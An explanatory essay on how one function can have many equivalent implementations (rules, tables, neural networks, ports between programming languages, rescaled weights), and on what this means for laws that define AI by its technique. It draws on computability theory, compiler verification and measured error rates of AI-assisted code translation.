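# Equivalent Implementations of the Same Function, and What They Mean for Laws That Define AI by Its Form

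## Functions, implementations and what a legal rule can be tied to

A computer program maps inputs to outputs. That mapping is the function the program computes, and the program is one implementation of it. Other implementations always exist, such as the same steps in another programming language, a table of ready-made answers, or a neural network, which is a chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear operations whose numerical settings usually come from training on data. Laws on artificial intelligence have to define which software they cover, and some define it by technique, such as machine learning or neural networks. A technique is part of the implementation, so a developer who can swap one implementation for another without changing any output may be able to move a product outside such a law. How often that would work depends partly on computer science and partly on the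 law's wording.

### One function, three implementations

Suppose a lender has two risk scores for each applicant, x and y, each a whole number from 0 to 3, and acts on the larger. A programmer can write this as an if-then rule that outputs x if x is at least y, and y otherwise.

The programmer could also list the 16 possible pairs with the answer beside each, without writing any rule. One row has the answer 0, three rows have 1, five have 2 and seven have 3. The program finds the row that matches the input pair and returns its answer.

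A small neural network does the same job with the formula ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. The network has two units, which apply ReLU to x and to y − x, and it adds their results. Its weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes, are 1 and 0 for x and y in the first unit, −1 and 1 for x and y in the second, and 1 and 1 for the two results in the final sum.

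| x | y | If-then rule | ReLU(x) | ReLU(y − x) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

For the other twelve pairs, when y is no larger than x, the difference y − x is zero or negative, so its unit contributes nothing and the sum is x. When y is larger, the sum is x + (y − x), which is y.

That argument holds only if x is never negative. If x = −2 and y = 5, the if-then rule returns 5, the network returns 0 + 7 = 7, and the table has no row to look up. The three programs match on the 16 pairs the lender uses but not on other inputs, so a claim that two programs are equivalent means little unless it specifies the inputs.

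A function can also have far more than three implementations. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) note in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* that infinitely many Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) compute each computable function. For example, a machine that outputs a number can be given an extra step that adds zero to the answer, then another, and so on, without changing the function it computes.

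### Properties of the function and properties of the program

Some properties of the lender's software hold for all three versions. Swapping x and y never changes the answer, and the answer is never lower than either score. Other properties, such as having 16 rows or containing a ReLU, each hold for only one version.

Dantsin and Wolpert define a property of programs as extensional if, whenever two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. Their example is robustness, meaning that small changes to the input produce only small changes in the output. Other properties are intensional, such as running time, since a slow program and a fast one can compute the same function. Length, programming language and memory use are intensional too. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) applies the same terms to programs and functions themselves, calling programs that compute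 the same function different intensional descriptions of one extensional thing, the function.

*Extensional collapse situations I* (2011) points out that whether a property is extensional or intensional depends on the mathematical model of what programs mean. It classes "takes more than 100 steps on input 0" as intensional and "gives no result on input 0" as extensional. If a contract treats an answer that arrives after ten seconds as wrong, response time becomes part of the output. The usual convention leaves time out and includes only which output goes with which input.

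Extensional properties are hard to check in general, even though they concern visible behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide any nontrivial extensional property for every possible program.

### Four relations that pass for sameness

People who say that two AI systems "do the same thing" may mean any of four relations. The strictest is exact equivalence, which means that the systems give the same output on every input. The if-then rule, the table and the network are exactly equivalent over the 16 pairs.

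Approximate equivalence allows a stated amount of error, which can be given either as the largest error on any input or as the share of inputs with a wrong output. Changing the network's weight on ReLU(x) in the final sum from 1 to 0.99 makes the output too low on the twelve pairs where x is above zero, but never by more than 0.03. Misprinting one row of the table, so that the pair (0, 3) gives 0, leaves the table right on 15 of the 16 pairs and wrong by 3 on the other. Rounding to the nearest whole number corrects all the altered network's outputs, but the misprinted table would still give the wrong result for an applicant with scores of 0 and 3.

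Agreement on a set of tests is weaker, because it covers only the inputs tested. A program that ignores y and always outputs x gives the right answer on the ten pairs where x is at least y, so it would pass if only those pairs were tested.

Real code can pass the same tests and still behave differently. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied patches (small changes that fix a reported fault) that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 faults from real Python projects. For the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, they had a language model write new tests meant to distinguish each patch from the human developers' fix. On average, 29.6% of these patches behaved differently from the human fix. In one case, a geometry program wrongly gave an error about imaginary coordinates. The human developers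 corrected the check. The AI tool's patch switched the check off in the setting where the fault appeared, which removed the error but also let in points that did have imaginary coordinates.

A patch that behaves differently is not necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 divergent patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly incorrect. Their method tried at most ten functions per patch, so a patch that showed no difference may still behave differently.

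Equal accuracy is a weaker condition still, since it compares only the total number of right answers. A program that always outputs x and one that always outputs y are each right on 10 of the 16 pairs, but they give the same answer only on the four pairs where x and y are equal. They therefore disagree on 75% of inputs despite having identical accuracy, which is the most disagreement possible at that accuracy. When each question has one right answer, two programs can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so two programs that each err on a share e of the questions can disagree on at most 2e. At 95% accuracy, the maximum is 10%.

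That ceiling is high for language models, and their actual disagreement reaches a good part of it. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions. Models of comparable accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. Among models scoring above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. The prompts were fixed and the models picked their answers without randomness, so chance does not explain the differences. The choice of model also changed the estimated effect of a literacy programme when Yang and Wang had eight models grade pupils' essays from its trial. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human graders.

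Similar total scores can hide how models' answers differ, as well as how many of them differ. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, describe two models of 70 billion parameters whose scores differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761, although one is better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Two smaller models scored 109 and 113 out of 250 on a task about humorous misspellings of names. One did about 30 percentage points better when the right option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C.

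A model's prediction about a particular person matters most to that person, and equally accurate models can differ on it. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) introduced the term predictive multiplicity for cases where competing models make conflicting predictions about the same people. Its examples include lending and predicting reoffending. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance can make different predictions for the same patient. A regulator who has approved one credit model for its accuracy therefore knows very little about how an equally accurate replacement will treat a given applicant.

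### What a legal definition has to do

A statute's definition of AI is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the purpose does reach. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, traces the requirements to avoid both errors to the principles that law should be proportionate and effective, and finds that existing definitions of AI fail both requirements. Many cover game-playing programs that do not need regulation. A definition based on achieving goals would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though regulators should worry about such a car.

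People bound by a law must also be able to apply it. Schuett asks that a definition be precise, understandable, usable with information people ordinarily have, and able to survive technical change. Precision is also a constitutional matter in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law is defective if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". These requirements conflict, because a short list of named techniques is easy to apply but may soon be out of date, while a phrase broad enough to last may cover much ordinary office software.

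Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators, find that drafters across jurisdictions face the same problem: a narrow definition is easy to evade, and a broad one covers ordinary software. The first definition of AI that the US Congress enacted, in a defence act of 2018, is an example of one that is too broad. A system needs to meet only one of its five alternatives. One covers techniques, "including machine learning", designed to approximate a cognitive task, which could arguably include basic statistical models and rule-based systems, according to the handbook's entry on the act. Another covers systems designed to think or act like a human and mentions neural networks by name. A lawyer could argue that this alternative covers the lender's two-unit network but not the if-then rule. The definition does little harm in the act itself,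 because Congress wrote it to organise and fund defence work, but it would cause problems for a regulator who borrowed it.

### Form, origin, function and use

Four main things can trigger a legal rule. A rule tied to form depends on how a system is built. A rule tied to origin depends on how someone made it, for instance by training it on data or by using a given amount of computation to train it. A rule tied to function depends on what the system does or can do, and a rule tied to use depends on the setting in which people use it.

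Published schemes group these features a little differently. Schuett has three categories: how a system is made, what it can do and what it is used for. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and sorted the features that definitions mention into production, function and mechanism (how a system does what it does). Both schemes combine form and origin, under "made" or "production". One reason to separate them is that identical systems can have different origins. A programmer can choose the six weights of the lender's network by hand, or a training procedure can find the same six numbers from examples. The two files would be identical, so inspecting them could not show whether either network "learned".

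The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), which funds research on detecting deepfakes, is a US example of a law tied to form. Its definition, which appears in the U.S. Code, describes a generative adversarial network as two neural networks that compete, one producing artificial outputs and the other trying to detect them. Congress evidently doubted that the technique would last, since the act's stated purpose also covers "other comparable techniques that may be developed in the future".

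The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter on consumer disclosures, defines a generative AI system partly by its origin, since the system must be one that "is trained on data". It must also simulate human conversation, which is a matter of function, and generate "non-scripted outputs", which is closer to form. The chapter joins these conditions with "and", so a system that fails any one of them falls outside the definition. The defence act joins its conditions with "or", so each added alternative can only widen the definition.

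*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by Sanders and Casar that has not become law, ties its ban largely to function. It would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. But it also relies on an intensional property, because it covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach that level, and equivalent programs can differ in how easy they are to modify. If the lender's scores changed to run from 0 to 4, for example, the table would need nine new rows, while the if-then rule would need no change.

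The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, signed in May 2026, ties legal duties to how a technology is used. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the earlier law focused on "high-risk" AI systems, while the new duties arise when automated tools materially influence consequential decisions about consumers. The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the company xAI delays it.

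If the lender replaces the network with the table, a rule that covers "systems containing a neural network" stops applying, though every applicant gets the same answer as before. If the rule was meant to protect applicants, it is now under-inclusive, and the lender only had to type 16 rows to escape it. The rule was arguably over-inclusive before the change, since a system that picks the larger of two numbers hardly needs regulating. Form is the most exposed of the four triggers to this problem because it is intensional by definition. Whenever a function has one implementation inside a form-based rule and another outside it, the rule treats identical behaviour differently.

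The same swap doesn't affect a rule tied to use, because the lender is still deciding on loans, but the law's definition of the covered technology might still exclude the table. A rule tied purely to function treats exact equivalents alike, but an approximate equivalent can fall below a threshold that the original meets. If duties begin at an output of 3, the network with the 0.99 weight falls outside the rule for the pair (3, 0) because its output is 2.97. A rule tied to origin is hard to interpret if the lender filled in the table by copying a trained network's answers, because nobody trained the table, yet everything in it came from training.

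Rules tied to form can still be sensible. Schuett rates definitions based on technique as precise and practicable, because developers know what they built. A lawmaker's concern is also sometimes intensional, meaning that it is about how a program computes its output. A law about energy consumption, or about whether an official can read and follow the steps behind a decision, should treat equivalent programs differently. The swap was also easy here because the example is tiny. With twenty scores instead of two, the table would need about 1.1 trillion rows.

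## Translating programs without changing what they do

Suppose the lender wants its risk program in Rust instead of Python. Rust can express the same function, and so can every other general-purpose language, as logicians showed between the 1930s and the 1950s. It is much harder to know whether a particular Rust version computes that function, no matter who or what wrote it. Translations often pass their makers' checks but turn out to be wrong.

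### Why every general-purpose language can express the same functions

A programming language is Turing-complete if it can express every computation that a Turing machine can carry out. Python, C, Rust and JavaScript are all Turing-complete, and they can all express the same functions.

A universal program U runs other programs. It takes the text of a program p and an input x, and returns whatever p would return on x, so U(p, x) = p(x). If p runs forever on x, so does U. Alan Turing described a machine that does this in 1936. The Python interpreter is an everyday example, since it reads a file of Python text and carries out the instructions in it. U has a fixed length, but p can be any length because U treats it as data. This makes it easy to show that a new language is Turing-complete without checking each function separately. It is enough to write an interpreter in the new language for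 one already known to be Turing-complete, because the new language can then compute everything the old one can.

The other tool is the logician Stephen Kleene's s-m-n theorem, named after his notation for fixing m of a program's inputs and leaving n open. Given a program q with two inputs, and a value a for the first, a simple procedure S produces a one-input program that behaves like q with a already filled in: S(q, a)(x) = q(a, x) for every x. For example, the lender's if-then rule outputs the larger of x and y. Fixing x at 2 gives a program that reads only y, and outputs 2, 2, 2 and 3 when y is 0, 1, 2 and 3. To make this program, S adds the line "x = 2" at the top of the rule and drops x from the list of inputs. S edits the text of q without running it, so S always finishes, even if q never does.

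With both tools in hand, a translator from Python to Rust takes one step. Someone writes an interpreter for Python in Rust. Call it I, so that I(p, x) is the output of the Python program p on input x. Such an interpreter must exist, because running Python programs is itself a computation and Rust can express every computation. Now fix the interpreter's first input at p. The result, T(p) = S(I, p), is a Rust program that reads x, and

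T(p)(x) = S(I, p)(x) = I(p, x) = p(x).

The first equality holds by the definition of T, the second by the s-m-n theorem, and the third because I is an interpreter. The construction doesn't rely on anything specific to Python or Rust, so it works between any two Turing-complete languages that people use.

The "Rust version" of the lender's program is a Python interpreter with the original Python code pasted inside it as text. It gives every applicant the right answer, but engineers wouldn't call it a rewrite. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents translate whole software projects, forbids agents to wrap the original program or call it from the new one.

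A judge would probably take the same view. This trick would technically escape a law covering programs written in Python, but not one covering neural networks, because the network can still be found inside the interpreter. Translating a program into another language usually leaves its technique unchanged. Even a genuine rewrite of a network from Python to Rust keeps the same weights and performs the same multiplications.

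### Rogers' theorem, padding and the Church–Turing thesis

The logician Hartley Rogers Jr. worked out which programming systems this argument covers. Logicians call a system acceptable if it can express every computable function, has a universal program, and has a procedure for fixing some of a program's inputs in advance, as in the s-m-n theorem. Rogers' equivalence theorem shows that translators exist in both directions between any two acceptable systems. Rogers also proved the stronger result that a computable procedure can pair the programs of the two systems so that every program in either system has exactly one partner, which computes the same function. Partners may still differ in length, speed or readability.

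The theorem fails without the condition about fixing inputs. In 1958 Richard Friedberg constructed a programming system with a universal program in which every computable function has exactly one program. A translator from Python into this system would have to turn any two Python programs that compute the same function into the same program. Comparing translations would then show whether any two Python programs are equivalent. No procedure can decide that in every case, so no such translator exists.

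Ordinary languages are at the other extreme. In any acceptable system, a mechanical procedure can list infinitely many equivalents of any given program. This result, the padding lemma, generalises the earlier example of a machine that adds zero to its answer, and it follows from applying the s-m-n theorem to an input that the program ignores. Padding would defeat a rule that identified banned software by its exact text or by a digital fingerprint of the file. It would not evade a rule about neural networks, because a padded network is still a network. The lemma does not guarantee that any of the equivalents has the form a developer wants.

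These results compare formal systems with one another, so they leave open whether some other kind of machine could compute a function that no Turing machine can. According to the Church–Turing thesis, no machine could do so by following a definite step-by-step procedure. The thesis is not a theorem, because "definite step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, and nobody can prove that a formal definition captures all of it. The evidence for the thesis is still very good. Turing machines, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and the general recursive functions are defined very differently, yet mathematicians proved that they define the same class of functions.

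The thesis hardly matters for AI law, because today's AI systems are already programs running on ordinary digital computers and the theorems apply to them directly. This includes a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance, which computes an ordinary function if the random numbers are counted among its inputs. The thesis would matter if a lawmaker defined AI as whatever conventional software could not compute even in principle, because that definition would cover nothing if the thesis is true.

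### What a compiler has to preserve

A compiler, the kind of translator programmers use every day, rewrites the source program as instructions for a processor instead of packing it into an interpreter. It has to preserve the program's observable behaviour, which includes what the program prints, writes to files and sends over a network, and whether it stops. It can change almost everything else. Compilers reorder internal steps, keep values in different places and delete calculations whose results the program never uses.

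Some languages do not fully specify how a program must behave. The C standard leaves the result of certain mistakes undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and if an input triggers this "undefined behaviour", the compiled program may do anything. Two correct compilers can therefore turn the same C file into programs that behave differently. Compiler correctness requires only that whatever the compiled program does is something the source program permits.

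Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria built a C compiler called CompCert and proved, with a computer checking the proof, that it has this property. For every C program that has no undefined behaviour and that CompCert succeeds in compiling, the resulting assembly code (a readable form of the processor's instructions) behaves in a way the C program allows, whatever the input. The proof was possible, even though no general method can compare arbitrary programs, because Leroy's team only had to reason about the steps of a single translator.

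The guarantee covers only the translation, so a C program that computes the wrong credit score will compute the same wrong score after compilation. The proof also depends on accurate formal descriptions of C and of the processor, and it stops at assembly code, which other tools turn into the final file. Within those limits, the guarantee seems to hold up very well. In 2011, a University of Utah team tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found bugs in every one, but the bugs in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

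Proving a whole compiler correct takes years, and few language pairs have anything like CompCert. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get some of the benefit with less work in *ForTress*, a system that translates scientific software from Fortran to Python. Their main example is rounding. Fortran's ANINT function rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. The obvious Python counterpart, np.round, rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. The functions agree on 2.25 and even on 1.5, so a tester could easily miss the difference. In a routine of Quantum ESPRESSO, a widely used materials program, replacing ANINT with np.round changed all three components of a result from −4 to 4. If the lender averaged its two scores and rounded, an applicant with scores of 2 and 3 would get a 3 in Fortran and a 2 in Python.

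Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but still many. Dai and colleagues asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to translate 50 snippets that use ANINT or a related function, six times each. The average number of mistranslations fell from 46.5 with version 4.6 to 34.5 with version 5.5. ForTress therefore has the model propose general translation rules instead of translating each line afresh, and ordinary software applies the rules the same way every time. For many of the rules, the model also tries to prove the rule right or wrong, and the proof checker Lean verifies the attempt. Lean accepted a proof that the np.round rule is wrong, with 5/2 as the counterexample, and then a proof that a repaired rule is right for every real number.

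Of 188 such audits, 121 ended in a proof that the rule is sound, some of them under extra conditions. Another 25 need extensions to the formal model or assumptions about outside code, and 42 need more work. The translated programs, which cover 105,631 lines of Fortran, matched the originals bit for bit on every test. But human experts have to confirm that the formal model describes the real languages, and the rounding proof applies to exact real numbers, while computers use rounded ones. This evidence is much weaker than CompCert's theorem, though much stronger than passing tests.

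### Three ports from 2026

Most AI-run translations are not backed by proofs. Three large ones from 2026 relied on tests and comparisons, which differ a lot in what they can establish.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory errors kept causing crashes. Sumner, who created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 to translate all the code into Rust, a language that rules out many such errors. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others looked for faults without having seen the first copy's reasoning. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks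 three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner checked the Rust version with Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same ones could run against both versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner skipped or deleted none of the tests, and adopted the Rust version only after it had passed on every platform.

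The two versions matched on a very large set of inputs, chosen by people who knew where Bun tends to break, but they still differed on others. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and failed after it, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different in each. In one place the Zig code called a function inside an "assert", a check that some condition holds. Zig runs that function in every build. The Rust counterpart, debug_assert!, is removed from the version that users get, along with the function call inside it, so the released build failed even though the developers' build worked. In another case, text with an odd number of bytes crashed the program because a Rust routine failed on the leftover last byte, which the Zig routine had ignored.

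One test checked that Bun would stop with an error when data was nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the data successfully and failed the test. Memory use is normally an intensional property, but here it changed the output. Sumner also wanted some behaviour to change. Version 1.4.0, the first in Rust, fixes 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the last Zig version, so Bun in Rust is not exactly equivalent to Bun in Zig.

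How far the result carries over to other software is less clear. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks a team needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Many companies have neither. Anthropic's guide to such projects suggests building the missing tests, and describes how its employee Mike Krieger ported Python code to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Krieger had Claude run seven realistic scenarios through both versions and compare the outputs until they matched. Claude then designed a larger test suite, ran it for four nights, and found small faults the scenarios had missed. The guide also recommends running any test suite on deliberately broken code to confirm that the tests fail.

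For laws that define AI by its form, how little work the Bun port took matters more than the fact that translation is possible, which was never in doubt. If a rewrite would take three engineers a year, a company has a strong reason to leave its product as it is, even if the rewrite would take it outside a statute. That reason is much weaker if the rewrite takes eleven days. However, the Bun port kept the original's design, and getting outside a definition of AI would usually mean changing the design.

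*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes a translation held to a stricter standard. Kling ported part of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a new web browser, from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust, and required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. This part turns JavaScript into a tree that represents the code's structure, then into bytecode, the compact instructions that the engine runs. Kling directed two AI coding tools through hundreds of small prompts over about two weeks. The new code passed 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own with no regressions. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output on every script they processed.

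Comparing bytecode catches more differences than comparing what a web page does. Two different pieces of bytecode might display one page identically and the next page differently, and Ladybird's check flags the difference in bytecode at once. Running both versions side by side also makes every page visited a test that nobody had to write. These tests can't cover scripts that nobody has run, so they show agreement only on tested inputs, although there are a great many of them and the comparison is exact.

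Because the bytecode had to be identical, the Rust code had to imitate how the C++ code assigns values to storage slots, and Kling admits that the result reads like translated C++. Bytecode is the output of the component Kling ported, though it is an internal detail to someone using the browser. The more of a system's inner workings a check counts as output, the more of the old form the new version has to keep, so a regulator who demanded this kind of match would be close to regulating form again.

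The remaining port is of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, used a language model to translate its roughly 648,000 lines of Rust into a far shorter Python program. The agent sends a task to a language model, carries out the commands the model returns, and repeats. The model's outputs vary from run to run, so exact comparison would make little sense, and Wang and Sengupta compared benchmark scores instead. The Python version solved 42.5% of the 80 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, against 47.5% for the Rust original. On 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it solved 73.8%, against 70.0% for the original.

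As with the multiple-choice tests, close scores hide disagreements on particular tasks. Of the 80 Terminal-Bench tasks, both versions solved 25, the Python version alone solved 9, and the Rust version alone solved 13. They disagreed on 22 tasks, although their totals differ by only four. That difference doesn't show which version is better, because 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 9 about half the time.

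It is hard to tell whether the translation caused any of those 22 disagreements. Wang and Sengupta attribute them to the model's randomness and small differences in the environment, and they may well be right. A natural check would be to run the Rust version twice on the same tasks and count how often its results differ. If they also differed about 22 times, the port would be as faithful as anyone could ask. If they differed only 5 times, something in the port or its set-up would be changing the results.

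The benchmarks were still useful for finding faults. The first complete translation passed 2,621 unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, but scored 0% on Terminal-Bench because a crude connection between the benchmark and the agent bypassed the agent's main program. Repairing the connection raised the score to 31.3%. The team then found a fault that the unit tests had missed. The Python version had been describing one of its tools to OpenAI's servers in a format they rejected, so it fell back on an older interface every time.

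### How often translations fail

Successful ports attract more attention than failed ones, so three projects are a poor guide to the usual error rate. The most careful measurement so far is Hassnain's *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026). Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust, and re-tested the 11 whose makers had released runnable versions of both the original C and their Rust translations. He ran both versions on newly generated inputs and compared every output, ignoring inputs on which the C has undefined behaviour.

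All 11 had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 separate defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126. For 81 of those 86, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would expose the fault. These are the figures for the six systems with the most translations in the re-test:

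| System | Its own check | Translations re-tested | Defective | Defective but accepted by its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Generated inputs and a model checker | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | Generated inputs | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| ACTOR | Hidden tests | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | Generated inputs | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| RustMap | Functional tests and log comparison | 94 | 14 | 1 |
| SACTOR | Each project's own tests | 34 | 5 | 5 |

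In total, 118 of the 968 translations were defective, or about one in eight. This pooled figure is only a rough guide, since some of the translations are whole programs and 185 of FLOURINE's do little more than read or set one field of a record. It is also likely to be too low, because the re-test misses some bugs. When Hassnain planted known bugs in working code, the re-test caught 20% of them for one system and up to 91% for another.

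VERT's check, in principle the most impressive, failed because of an error in its set-up. It used a model checker, a tool that can prove a property for every input in a given range, and its records list 90 translations that passed. The tool never reached the comparison in any of the 90, and it reported success because it had found nothing to refute. One of the translations was supposed to compute n(2n − 1), which is 15 when n is 3, but the Rust code computes n² and returns 9. Even a working comparison would have missed this mistake, because the range contained only 0 and 1, where the two formulas agree.

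Checks worked when they compared complete outputs on the right inputs. FLOURINE's logs show that its check rejected all six of its defective files, but its makers released them anyway, apparently because they picked the wrong version. Only one of the 34 systems in the survey had its check tested on translations known to be wrong.

Larger programs are harder to translate. Li and colleagues gave AI agents 21 real projects to translate and kept the tests hidden from them. The agents passed an average of 91.3% of the tests for projects under 10,000 lines and 15.3% for projects over 50,000. They used models from late 2025 and had four hours per project. The Bun port succeeded on ten times as much code a few months later, but its translators could see the tests, had 11 days, and had an expert correcting the process, so the two results don't show how much of the improvement came from better models.

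The available tests may also leave much of the code unexamined. In *ReCodeAgent*, Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) define a correct translation as one whose functions match the originals on all inputs, but acknowledge that in practice they check only some. Their system passed 86.5% of 2,107 tests across 118 projects, compared with 25.7% for earlier tools. In one project, however, the original tests ran only 38.7% of the lines. The system writes extra tests to fill such gaps, which raised average coverage from 70.8% to 85.4%.

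Some measured failures are not caused by errors in the translated program. *ReCodeAgent* includes a case in which 57 tests failed because the tests themselves were mistranslated. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) studies such "false failures". Its annotators inspected 150 failed translations by GPT-4o, looking for causes in compiler settings, missing libraries and badly converted tests.

A translation can also be better than the original. In 12 of Hassnain's 160 defects, the Rust version follows a bug fix or a recorded expected answer where the C version does not. Hassnain counts these as defects because the C version is the standard of comparison, which is the right choice for a study of equivalence. A regulator who had approved the C program might welcome the fix but would still have to decide whether the approval covers a program that gives some people a different answer.

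## Different weights that compute the same function

A network's weights can also change without affecting any output. A line of algebra is enough to prove this, while most translations between languages can't be proved equivalent so easily. It is harder to determine how far a network's function fixes its weights, and the answer depends on the kind of network.

### Swapping and rescaling hidden units

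The lender's network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). Its two ReLU units are called "hidden" units because they sit between the inputs and the output. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a programmer can swap the two units, along with their weights, without changing the function the network computes.

The other basic change rescales the weights into and out of a unit. It works because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive number c, since multiplying z by c doesn't change its sign. Doubling the weights into the first unit makes it output ReLU(2x) = 2 × ReLU(x), and halving the weight out of it cancels the doubling.

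| Version | Into unit 1 | Into unit 2 | Out of the units | Output for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| First unit rescaled | 2, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3 |

A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings (512 × 511 × … × 1), which is about 10¹¹⁶⁶. Two such layers together have about 10²³³³. Rescaling adds infinitely many more versions, since each unit can have its own positive factor. On a real computer, their outputs may differ in the last digit, because rounding depends on the size of the numbers and the order of addition.

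In *GENNI*, Lengyel, Highnam and colleagues (2020) found equivalent weights by search instead of algebra. They started from random weights and used gradient descent, the usual training method, to match a given network's outputs. For a two-unit ReLU network, the weights they found lay on two intersecting curved surfaces, as expected from swapping units and rescaling weights. The plot also had a hole that neither swapping nor rescaling obviously explains.

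Some networks have further equivalents because of their particular weights. Suppose the lender adds a third unit, ReLU(−y). Scores are never negative, so this unit always outputs 0, and changing its outgoing weight from 1 to 1,000 has no effect. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists both this case and that of identical units, where only the sum of the outgoing weights matters, so weights of 1 and 1 could become 5 and −3. *Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based Training of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with three ReLU units that take the same input u and have outgoing weights of 1. If their incoming weights are all positive, only the sum of those weights affects the output. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 therefore compute the same function as weights of 2, 2 and 2, which is 6u for positive u and 0 otherwise.

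The function doesn't fix the number of units either. A developer can replace any unit with two copies and halve their outgoing weights. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, give a less obvious example using the clipped ReLU, which turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. This operation, ρ, satisfies ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1), so two different units can replace one. Repeating this replacement produces ever larger networks that compute the same function. A model's parameter count is therefore an intensional property.

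### When the function does fix the weights

In 1993 Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag published *For neural networks, function determines form*, whose title seems to contradict all of this. The paper is one of several that prove theorems about which networks of a given kind can compute the same function, and these theorems apply only to networks without duplicate or idle units.

The clearest results concern networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped operation, in place of ReLU. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a developer can flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit without changing the function. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that, in networks with one hidden layer, sign flips and swaps of units are the only such changes, provided that no smaller network computes the same function. A layer of 512 tanh units then has finitely many equivalent settings, though more than 10¹³²⁰.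 Charles Fefferman extended Sussmann's result to deeper networks under extra conditions, and Vlačić and Bölcskei settled the question for tanh networks in general. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys Sussmann's result and its successors.

ReLU networks are more complicated, but the lender's is small enough to work out by hand. Over all real values of x and y, its output is a surface of flat pieces that meet along two creases, where x = 0 and where y = x. A ReLU unit makes a crease where its input is zero, so any two-unit ReLU network with this output needs one unit for each crease. The sharpness of the crease fixes the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The only remaining choice is which side of the crease the unit is active on. Reversing a unit replaces ReLU(z) with ReLU(−z), which is lower by z. Reversing the first unit would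 therefore lower the output by x, reversing the second by y − x, and reversing both by y. None of these is zero everywhere, so swapping the units and rescaling their weights are the only changes that preserve the function.

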